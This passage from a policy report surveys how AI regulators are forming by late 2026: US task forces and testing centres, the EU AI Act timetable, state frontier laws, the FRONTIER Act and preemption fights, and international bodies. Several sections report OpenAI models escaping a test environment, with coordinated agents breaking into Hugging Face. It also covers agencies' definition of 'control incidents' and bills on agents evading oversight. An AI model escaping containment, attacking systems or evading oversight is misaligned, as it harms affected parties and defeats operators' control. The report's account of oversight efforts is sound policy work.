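Days later, on 13 October, Attorney General Todd Blanche created a task force at the Justice Department to coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI and to act as the department's main contact with Clayton's group. ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* reports that the new task force took over the staff and open cases of an AI task force that the previous attorney general had announced nine months earlier.

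The Justice Department's task force can draw on enforcement powers, but will use them mainly against those who misuse AI. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), its targets are foreign states, criminal organisations, and individuals or companies engaged in fraud or other unlawful conduct. It will also advise on laws and regulations that promote AI "without burdensome regulation".

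### Do early bodies make later regulators easier to build?

Supporters of creating informal bodies early can cite the experience these bodies have gained in testing models. A new regulator needs people who know how to do this, and few governments employed any in 2023. By 2026, the British and American institutes had both tested unreleased models from leading companies.

CAISI's work in October 2026 illustrates a method that a regulator could reuse. Three months after AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, the centre joined the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in publishing ten voluntary practices for handling such incidents. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, the practices draw partly on the centre's experience of testing frontier models securely.

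The guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's rules or safeguards. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) explains that an agent that misbehaves because an attacker slipped it hidden instructions does not count, since somebody did instruct it. The agencies also defined near misses. Any law that makes companies report incidents will need definitions like these, and lawmakers can now copy or amend the agencies' versions. These are only a few weeks old and may not be well tested, but they come from people who have watched models misbehave.

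The June order may have had a similar effect. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), a law firm's briefing, suggested that the voluntary framework could become a foundation for stronger federal oversight. Five months later, the House bill for compulsory reviews assigned them to the same agency as the order had, the NSA, with the same initial period of 30 days. Its sponsors could work from an existing procedure, though the bill may never pass.

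This argument depends on the staff staying and their methods surviving. The British institute has had the money to keep both. CAISI has lost staff, has no permanent director and no longer publishes its evaluations, so a future regulator might inherit confidential files but few of the people who wrote them. OpenAI has urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support, which suggests that at least one company it tests sees this weakness as a problem.

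Voluntary schemes can also weaken the case for a law, because ministers can say that the problem is already being dealt with. This effect is hard to measure, and it may soon matter less in the United States. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies.

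Britain took almost six and a half years to move its fertility clinics from voluntary to statutory licensing. If AI oversight followed the same timeline, Britain would have an AI regulator with binding powers in late 2029 and the United States would have one in mid-2030. This is only one case, and the voluntary licensing body was meant to be temporary, whereas the Trump administration has announced no plan to replace CAISI with a regulator.

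## AI regulators created by legislation

A regulator with lasting powers over AI developers has usually needed a statute, which takes longer than the executive decisions that created the testing institutes. In the European Union, more than five years passed between the proposal of a law and the start of enforcement powers over the most capable models. American states have moved faster, mostly by giving the work to existing offices or private auditors. Congress has produced many designs for a federal regulator but has not passed a law to create one.

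### The European Union's timetable

The European Commission proposed the AI Act 19 months before the release of ChatGPT. The proposal regulated uses of AI, with strict duties for uses it classed as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. Legislators added rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations, and the AI Office, a part of the Commission, supervises those models.

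| Step | Date | Time since proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposes the Act | 21 Apr 2021 | – |
| Commission creates the AI Office | 24 Jan 2024 | 2 years 9 months |
| Act enters into force | 1 Aug 2024 | 3 years 3 months |
| Duties for general-purpose models begin | 2 Aug 2025 | 4 years 3 months |
| Enforcement powers over those models begin | 2 Aug 2026 | 5 years 3 months |
| Duties begin for high-risk uses listed in the Act | 2 Dec 2027 | 6 years 7 months |
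| Duties begin for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 Aug 2028 | 7 years 3 months |

The AI Office predates the Act because the Commission could create it by an internal decision. The Commission planned for the Office to have more than 140 staff. During the first year that developers' duties applied, the Office had to rely on their cooperation. Since August 2026 the Commission, acting through the Office, can demand documents, run its own tests on a model, and require a developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model. It can also impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

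The Commission also enforces the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms, so that law's record gives some idea of how long the first binding decision might take. Its duties first applied to the largest platforms in late August 2023, and the Commission sent X a formal request for information seven weeks later. The Commission made commitments by TikTok legally binding after about 11 months and imposed its first fine, on X, after 27 months. At the same pace, the first binding decision on a general-purpose AI model would come in about July 2027 and the first fine in about November 2028. This is only one precedent, and the AI Office supervises fewer companies but faces harder technical questions.

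National governments were slower than the Commission. Most of the 27 member states missed the 2 August 2025 deadline to name the authorities that would enforce the rest of the Act. Counts of the late countries vary because some governments had chosen an authority but had not passed the law that would give it powers. Germany, for example, had chosen its telecoms and energy regulator. The delay matters more for high-risk uses than for frontier models, which the AI Office supervises centrally.

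The EU's high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The technical standards that companies needed were late, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed a postponement. National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, had entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline. The EU postponed the duties in about eight months, after taking more than three years to enact them, so a start date in a statute is not certain.

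Britain has no comparable law. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation for the few companies developing the most powerful models, but the government had not introduced a frontier AI bill by the end of 2026.

South Korea's parliament passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and the law took effect on 22 January 2026. The Act gives the country's AI safety institute a legal basis and leaves supervision to the science ministry. The ministry promised companies a grace period of at least a year before it would impose fines, so South Korea is unlikely to penalise anyone under the Act before 2027.

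### American states: new duties, few new offices

California's first attempt, SB 1047, introduced in February 2024, would have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, whose tasks included approving changes to the definition of a covered model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it focused on the largest models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which did not create a board.

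| Law | Enacted | Who does the work | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Sep 2025 | The emergency services office receives incident reports; the attorney general enforces | Jan 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Dec 2025 | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Jan 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Jul 2026 | Independent auditors hired by developers | Audits from 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Sep 2026 | Private verifiers designated by a state agency | Designations by 2028 |

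New York's law provides the clearest example of a new public office for frontier AI. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that added the office to the legislature's original bill and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The office begins inside a department that already supervises banks and insurers, so it can rely on an existing administration, but its staff will have to learn about AI models.

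The Illinois law is the first in any state to require annual independent audits of frontier models, according to Mondaq's *AI* (2026). Under the 2025 text of another California measure, AB 1405, the state's Government Operations Agency would have to set up a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct by January 2027. The register would help customers find auditors but would not by itself make any developer hire one.

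States move quickly partly because their laws require less. In California, SB 53 took effect less than two years after an earlier bill, SB 1047, was introduced, but it mainly requires developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Developers do not need official approval under SB 53 before releasing a model.

Bills in some states have failed. In Utah, Republican lawmaker Doug Fiefia proposed similar duties for large developers, with incident reports going to the state's AI policy office. The bill cleared a state House committee without dissent. In February 2026, the White House called it "unfixable" in a letter to the state senate's majority leader, and it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia then defeated a sitting state senator in a primary, and he plans to reintroduce the bill.

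### Congress in 2026: from a 269-page draft to a rewrite

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a graduate degree in AI, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June, two days after President Trump signed an order on voluntary early access to models.

The draft would have turned the government's testing centre, CAISI, into a regulator of auditors. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the centre would gain a basis in law, special pay for technical experts and $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, about ten times its present budget. It would license independent verification organisations, and every large frontier developer would have to hire one. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) adds that the audits would take place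 every six months and the rules for them would lapse after three years unless Congress renewed them.

The sponsors split their bill into 11 because a single bill on so many subjects could have gone to as many as eight House committees (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The House Science Committee approved a batch of them that summer, though Saxena counts 11 approved bills and Mondaq counts 10. One text from the committee would give the Commerce Department 60 days after enactment to establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation. None of the approved bills had reached the House floor by 17 September.

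The rules for frontier developers went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July. It covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out three tiers, with the duties adding up from one to the next:

| Developer | Size test | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|
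| Any frontier developer | None | Report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue over $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development in three years | Published safety plan; yearly independent audit |
| Very large | Revenue over $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development in three years | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development or use in an emergency. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning roughly 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion of damage in one incident, would have to refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. A suspension could last up to 45 days on a preliminary finding and 90 days on a full written one. Renewing a suspension would require a new finding, and the developer could challenge it in court.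 No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on these grounds, so the bill would also remove some government discretion.

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would be responsible for most of the other work and would have 180 days to issue three sets of rules. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that a single line in the bill's definitions creates the post. The bill drops the June draft's funding and special hiring powers and does not mention CAISI. This is a serious flaw if the regulator is meant to start quickly, because the 180-day deadline would not supply the staff needed to meet it. The Chemical Safety Board, for instance, opened more than seven years after Congress authorised it.

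Trahan outlined a revised version on 19 November, after Democrats won both houses of Congress. It includes an Office of AI Security, which could give the regulator the structure that the July bill lacked. Lau and colleagues cite a *Politico* report that the rewrite also expands incident reporting and adds audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him. On the same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, released an outline of another bill, the SAFE AI Act.

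Obernolte had hoped the House could combine the pieces of the original package and vote on them in December. The full text of Trahan's revision was still unpublished at the end of November. On 4 December, AP reported that lawmakers had no clear consensus on which core ideas could make it into a final law.

### Did the Hugging Face break-in act as a trigger?

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broken into Hugging Face. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* reports that hundreds of AI agents coordinated in the attack. The incident is a useful test of the theory that triggering events lead to new regulators, because its date is clear and members of Congress cited it by name.

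| Proposal | Made public | Who would oversee developers |
|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Autumn 2025 | Testing programme in the Energy Department |
| Great American AI Act draft | 4 Jun 2026 | CAISI and licensed verifiers |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Jun 2026 | Commerce Department |
| **OpenAI's disclosure** | **21 Jul 2026** | |
| FRONTIER Act | 23 Jul 2026 | Under Secretary of Commerce and licensed verifiers |
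| AI Kill Switch Act | 23 Jul 2026 | Homeland Security Department |
| Rep. Ro Khanna's proposal | Sep 2026 | New federal agency |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Sep 2026 | Commerce Secretary and government auditors |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | 19 Nov 2026 | Office of AI Security |

Several of the main ideas predate the break-in. The AI Risk Evaluation Act, from Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal, would require developers to submit their most powerful models for government testing before release. The Energy Department would have 90 days to start the tests, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require developers to report dangerous behaviour within seven days. Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*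 lists attempts to evade human oversight among the events covered, so lawmakers were already considering this type of incident.

The FRONTIER Act appeared two days after the disclosure but cannot have been a response to it, because its main parts come from the June draft and the sponsors' summary is dated 21 July. The timing probably helped the bill get attention.

The AI Kill Switch Act is a less clear case. It would let the Homeland Security Department order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous system, with fines of up to $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency order. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An 'AI Kill Switch'* reports that the sponsors cited the break-in when they announced the bill. They also cited the two Anthropic models that the government had restricted in June. Two days is little time to write a bill and find sponsors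 in both parties, so the incident more likely affected how the bill was launched than why it was written.

Congress's immediate reaction was otherwise limited. In late July, the Los Angeles Times commentary *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) complained that people were mostly treating the break-in as a mistake to learn from, without new laws. The reaction surged seven weeks after the disclosure, when Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

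Within days of Coxon's warning, Khanna called for a new agency like those for nuclear energy and aviation. Hawley opened an investigation into the break-in. Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules, according to Boston 25 News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*. A few days later, 107 House Democrats asked the Speaker to cancel a recess and vote on AI safeguards.

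This sequence partly supports the triggering-event theory. The break-in gave lawmakers a concrete example, but they treated the issue as urgent only after a personal warning and then calls by industry leaders to slow down. These causes are hard to separate, especially because an election was approaching. Unlike most of the disasters that led to earlier safety laws, the break-in killed nobody.

By 4 December, 136 days had passed since OpenAI's disclosure, already longer than Congress took to respond in the fastest earlier cases. It acted within 73 days after the steamboat disasters on the *Moselle* and the *Henry Clay* and after the attacks of September 2001. The median response took about two years, a pace that would put a founding law for an AI regulator in mid-2028.

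### Preemption

The dispute most likely to delay a federal law is over preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same matter. Technology companies want a single set of national rules. Many state lawmakers and campaigners fear that Congress would replace existing state protections with weaker ones.

Opponents of preemption won the first large vote in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.

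In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a statement that federal regulation already overrides some state AI laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) also reports that Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on challenges from xAI and the Justice Department. Federal pressure may therefore change state laws even if courts never accept the legal theory behind it.

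The bill's authors have tried three versions:

| Version | State laws it would displace |
|---|---|
| June draft | Laws that specifically regulate how companies develop AI models, for three years |
| July bill | New duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting |
| November revision | Only laws less protective than the federal one |

Each version would preempt less state law than the one before. The June draft would have preempted some laws that have little to do with catastrophe, including a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. More than 200 state lawmakers signed a letter against it. Opposition also came from the right. Representative Chip Roy of Texas called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

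The July bill did not affect laws on the use of AI, but its ban on "new" duties raised the question of whether it covered laws that states had already passed. According to the sponsors' summary, the clause targets the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois.

The November version sets a federal floor, a minimum that states may exceed. This removes much of the objection to preemption, but also much of what industry wanted from preemption. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, told a panel on 1 December that the real question was whether the country would have "a harmonized national approach or not". Under a floor, a company could still face different rules in different states, and someone would have to decide whether a state law is more protective.

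*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes the same event, where Fiefia argued that "three years is a lifetime in AI" and that a freeze would stop states from responding to new risks. He accepted that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. Alan Butler of EPIC wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections. Schruers warned that inconsistent rules would burden small businesses most. This argument is weaker for frontier laws, which mostly exempt small companies.

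A compromise seems possible in principle, since even some defenders of state laws accept a federal role in catastrophic risk. But preemption is the main thing Congress can offer companies in return for accepting a regulator. Industry has less reason to help pass a bill that includes little of it, and a bill that includes a lot loses Democrats and some conservatives.

For now, state frontier laws put pressure on Congress but also make federal inaction easier to tolerate. A court ruling that struck down those laws could make the need for a federal regulator more urgent, as the 1886 ruling on railway rates did.

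### Rival committees and what companies say they support

AI involves so many subjects that no single congressional committee has jurisdiction over all AI legislation. The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the House Science Committee. In the Senate, the Commerce Committee oversees the department that would house the regulator, while other committees handle intelligence, homeland security and banking.

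Several senators have proposed a select committee to coordinate work on AI. Ruben Gallego asked for one on 9 September and Ben Ray Luján on 24 September. *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (Keith, 2026) reports that Luján's version would hold hearings and recommend policy without displacing existing committees. In November, John Hickenlooper pressed both candidates for Senate Democratic leader to create one. One candidate, Chris Van Hollen, supported a joint committee, but on 1 December the Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer, who had not stated a position.

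Lawmakers who already hold power over AI bills were less enthusiastic. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, said that taking the issue away from his committee and others "makes no sense", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. In the House, some incoming Democratic committee leaders were lobbying against a similar panel to protect their own jurisdictions. They also have a practical argument, since a new committee would need members, staff and an agreed remit before it could help with a bill. But without some coordination, the existing committees could produce several partial laws that each give a different department a role in overseeing AI.

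Earlier attempts at coordination produced little legislation. In 2023 Schumer organised nine closed forums on AI for senators, which led to a report in 2024. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) argue in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* that several AI bills failed partly because the secrecy left the public with little understanding of them. Schumer blamed Republicans for leaving the negotiations. The public now knows far more about AI than it did in 2023, so disagreement over preemption may be a bigger obstacle this time than secrecy.

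Companies say they support federal rules but differ on what the rules should contain. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, said in September that both large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure and outside audits. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that two trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, backed the June draft. That draft had the broadest preemption of the three versions.

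Anthropic has written its own bill. According to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly assess developers and their models. The bill uses damage thresholds close to the FRONTIER Act's and the same 72-hour deadline for reporting an imminent risk. The largest difference is that the FRONTIER Act lets the Commerce Secretary stop a model, while Anthropic's bill would make the department ask a federal judge to do so. Anthropic's bill would also override certain state laws. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

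Anthropic has an obvious interest in judicial control, because the government forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. The proposal has some merit for companies and critics who distrust the administration, since a judge is harder to pressure than a government department. But judicial control might be slow in an emergency.

Companies' positions can change while a bill is being considered. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI openly advocated licensing for powerful frontier models in 2023, and that political opinion then turned sharply against regulation. A company's general support for a law is therefore weak evidence that it will support a particular bill when it comes to a vote.

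### The president's veto and his power to dismiss regulators

Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They can pass a bill in the House without Republican votes, but in the Senate they would need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that end debate on most legislation. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so they would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators even if every Democrat voted to override.

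Trump's consent is doubtful. In September, Republican leaders including Cruz and Senate Majority Leader John Thune were negotiating with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar over a bill that would make developers show they were taking reasonable precautions and let the Commerce Secretary send in government auditors to test models. The president suggested that he would not sign new rules, because existing powers were adequate, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). But Republican interest in these talks makes a veto-proof bill at least conceivable. Public opinion may help. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote.

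Lawmakers could also attach AI rules to a bill that Congress has to pass, such as the annual defence bill. Congress overrode Trump's December 2020 veto of that year's bill, which included the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act. The act created a White House office to coordinate AI research. In late 2026, members of both parties were trying to add limits on chip exports to the defence bill. A regulator would be a larger and more controversial addition.

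Even if Congress passed a law creating an AI regulator, the regulator might not be independent. Congress has long protected the heads of some agencies by allowing the president to dismiss them only for reasons such as neglect of duty. In March 2025 Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission, without giving such a reason. The Supreme Court let the dismissal stand that September while it considered her case, *Trump v. Slaughter*. In that case, the administration challenged a 1935 precedent that had upheld the protection.

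The case matters most for an AI commission modelled on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose members have similar legal protection. Without that protection, a president could replace commissioners who ordered a favoured company to withdraw an AI model. The case matters less for the FRONTIER Act, because that July bill would put its regulator under the Commerce Secretary from the start.

Democrats want a regulator soon, but a law passed before January 2029 would give the regulator's powers to an administration that many of them distrust. The July bill offers some protection through court review, private verifiers and a right for state attorneys general to enforce parts of the law. If Democrats consider that too little, they may prefer to investigate AI companies for two years and legislate under the next president. A law creating the regulator in 2029 would come roughly three years after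 the Hugging Face break-in, a shorter lag than for four of the ten disaster-driven laws in the historical sample.

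## International bodies for AI: what exists and what is proposed

At the end of 2026, no international body outside the European Union can inspect an AI developer or order it to do anything. Governments have instead set up forums, a scientific panel and a network of testing institutes, and agreed on a human rights treaty. In the table below, "first output" means the first meeting, joint test or summit.

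| Arrangement | Proposal | Agreement | First output | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Advisory body appointed, Oct 2023 | General Assembly resolution, Aug 2025 | First meetings, Jul 2026 | Reports and discussion |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | Study committee, Sep 2019 | Opened for signature, Sep 2024 | Not in force at the end of 2025 | Binds its parties; no inspections |
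| Network of national institutes | May 2024 | First meeting, Nov 2024 | First joint test, Nov 2024 | Voluntary testing |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Jul 2025 | Signed, Jul 2026 | First summit, later in 2026 | Cooperation and technical help |
| US–China incident channel and dialogue | Sep 2026 | Agreed in outline, Sep 2026 | Channel still being set up in Nov 2026 | Warnings and discussion |

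The UN panel first met 33 months after the advisory body was appointed, which is close to the three-year median for earlier international bodies without inspectors.

### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

UN Secretary-General António Guterres appointed an advisory body on AI in October 2023. Its final report, published in September 2024, recommended a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue, and governments accepted both ideas that month at the UN's Summit of the Future. The report deferred a stronger institution, with powers of verification and enforcement, until the risks became more serious.

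In *Architecture Without an Architect*, Chesterman (2026) recalls that governments at the summit had "no appetite and even less money" for anything more ambitious. He was the advisory body's principal researcher when it wrote the report.

The General Assembly took another 11 months to agree on the details. Its resolution of August 2025 provided for a panel of 40 experts to publish a yearly summary of the evidence, and excluded military AI. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the members by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against. Chesterman dates the panel's first meeting to July 2026, the month of the first Global Dialogue in Geneva.

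A smaller group of governments did similar work much faster. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, they commissioned a scientific report on AI safety. An interim version came out six months later. The full report followed in January 2025 with contributions from 33 countries, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025). The safety report's organisers could use staff at the British institute and did not need a vote in the General Assembly.

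The slower UN process gives more countries a say. Chesterman cites a 2024 UN estimate that only the seven G7 members had joined all seven of the most important international AI initiatives, while about a hundred states had joined none.

### A European treaty and a network of institutes

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its AI convention for signature on 5 September 2024. Parties must make sure public authorities' use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. For private companies, a government can either apply the treaty's rules or take other measures with the same aim. The convention exempts national security and defence, and it doesn't require anyone to test frontier models. Governments report to a conference of the parties, which has no inspectors.

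The convention needs only five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council members. The United States, Britain and the EU signed on the first day, but the treaty was not in force at the end of 2025, almost 16 months later. The atomic energy agency's statute received 18 ratifications in nine months. A low threshold therefore doesn't guarantee that a treaty will take effect quickly when governments see little urgency.

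The network of institutes formed much faster because it needed no ratification. Governments announced the plan in Seoul in May 2024, and the network first met in San Francisco that November with ten members, including the EU. By then American, British and Singaporean experts had led a joint test of a Meta model. Such tests help the institutes learn why two teams can get different results from the same model, a problem any future inspectorate would have to solve.

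In December 2025 the network's members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their names. Chesterman sees a wider change in mood, noting that the 2025 summit in Paris replaced "AI Safety" with "AI Action" and reminded many attendees of a trade show. The network has survived these changes, but it does not include China and can do only what its members' institutes have the staff and permission to do.

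### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) on 26 July 2025, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026). Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan among them and notes that UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony. The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club* points out that none of the original 29 was a G7 or EU country. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The total later reached 38.

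It is unclear exactly when WAICO began to exist. President Xi Jinping announced in July that it had come into being, but La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro* quotes a foreign ministry spokesman as saying that China was the first country to ratify the agreement. Mchunu (2026), in *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization, With 38 Founding Members*, a blog post based on the ministry's briefing, places that ratification in November, so no government had completed ratification when Xi made his announcement. The spokesman also said that China would now promote the organisation's "physical operation", which suggests that WAICO did not yet have much of an office or staff.

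Клерк.ру's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* gives another date for the agreement's entry into force, 26 November 2026, which it also gives for the Russian government's decree accepting the agreement. This is probably the date of the decree only, because Tatar-inform's *Кабмин РФ принял соглашение о создании всемирной организации по ИИ* reports that the government told its foreign ministry to notify China of the decision, so Russia still had a formal step to take.

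WAICO's stated purposes mostly concern spreading AI. Клерк.ру lists exchanging technology, coordinating national strategies, running joint research and education projects, and introducing AI into industry and medicine. Neither it nor Xinhua mentions inspections or binding rules for developers. The organisation's structure seems unsettled. At its first summit, in Beijing, Iran proposed a department for AI ethics, and an Iranian official said some members liked the idea, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*.

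The Business Times argues that WAICO can shape how countries use AI without formal authority. That is plausible for poorer members, which may adopt whatever technology and standards China offers. Influence over the most capable American models is less plausible, because the United States is not a member and WAICO has no agreed access to American companies.

### The US–China channel and dialogue

The United States and China had held an earlier official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but no second round followed. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

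The next attempt came at a summit in Washington in September 2026. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, report that the leaders finished without a formal AI agreement, although US officials had announced beforehand plans for an incident line. China's foreign ministry said the outcomes were a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November. The White House gave a similar account.

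The two governments had not published important details. The investor Stephen Wu, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, a break-in by an AI system or a market crash, and who would answer at each end. The same article cites Christopher LaRoche, a researcher who worries about AI agents from one country getting into the other's sensitive infrastructure. It is unclear how either government would convince the other that such an intrusion was not deliberate.

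Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported on 11 November that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries were still establishing the channel. He also expected them to share methods for testing advanced models before release. This is the closest the two governments have come to discussing oversight of developers, but sharing methods would not give either side access to the other's models.

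Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed AI should not take major military actions on its own, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). China promised more cooperation on AI in its account of the meeting. The next day Trump announced that the two countries would create "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that nobody had explained what the guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply.

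The US–China Board of Trade, another new body, gives a rough idea of how soon the AI dialogue might meet. The two countries set up the board after a summit in May 2026, and it first met, by video, on 13 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. If the AI dialogue also took six months, its first formal session would be in about March 2027. Anyone writing a forecasting question would have to specify whether an hour-long meeting of the two presidents already counts.

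### An agency by 2028, or one step at a time

According to *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Robinson proposed in 2025 that the UN convene an international AI agency, with an initial version by 2028. This is the most definite date for such an agency. Robinson wants the United States and China to begin negotiating immediately, and the two governments would have to strike a "Grand Bargain" on developing AI together.

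Earlier international bodies without inspectors took a median of three years to set up, and those with inspectors took 12. Counting from 2025, those medians give 2028 and 2037. An agency that only shared test methods and incident reports could perhaps open by 2028 if the US–China dialogue went well. An agency with the right to enter data centres almost certainly could not open by then, because negotiations to create it had not started by the end of 2026.

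Choosing the UN is also a problem. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States totally rejected attempts by international bodies to take centralised control of AI. An agreement between the United States and China that the UN joined later would fit American policy better.

A slower and more detailed plan comes from Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, which he wrote in September 2024. It has four institutions, each building on the ones before it:

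1. National regulators require companies to assess risks before large training runs, protect their models, accept audits of data centres and pass tests before release.
2. An international agency monitors whether each country's rules meet a common standard.
3. A chips agreement bars exports of the most advanced AI chips to countries that the agency has not certified.
4. A joint project of the United States, its allies and private companies takes over the largest training runs.

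Belfield sets no deadline and thinks that building all four may take years or decades. He does divide the agency's growth into five phases, so it is possible to check how far governments have come:

| Phase | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Run the first tests of frontier models | British and American institutes published results in 2024 |
| Develop the network of institutes | Working since 2024, without binding powers |
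| Agree on safeguards through the AI summits | Voluntary company pledges only |
| Monitor whether countries comply | Not started |
| Try out audits and inspections of data centres | Not started |

Governments finished or began the first two phases within a few months of the paper's publication, then made little progress on the third. The third phase may be harder. Governments give up little by running tests and joining a network, but agreed safeguards would limit what their companies may do.

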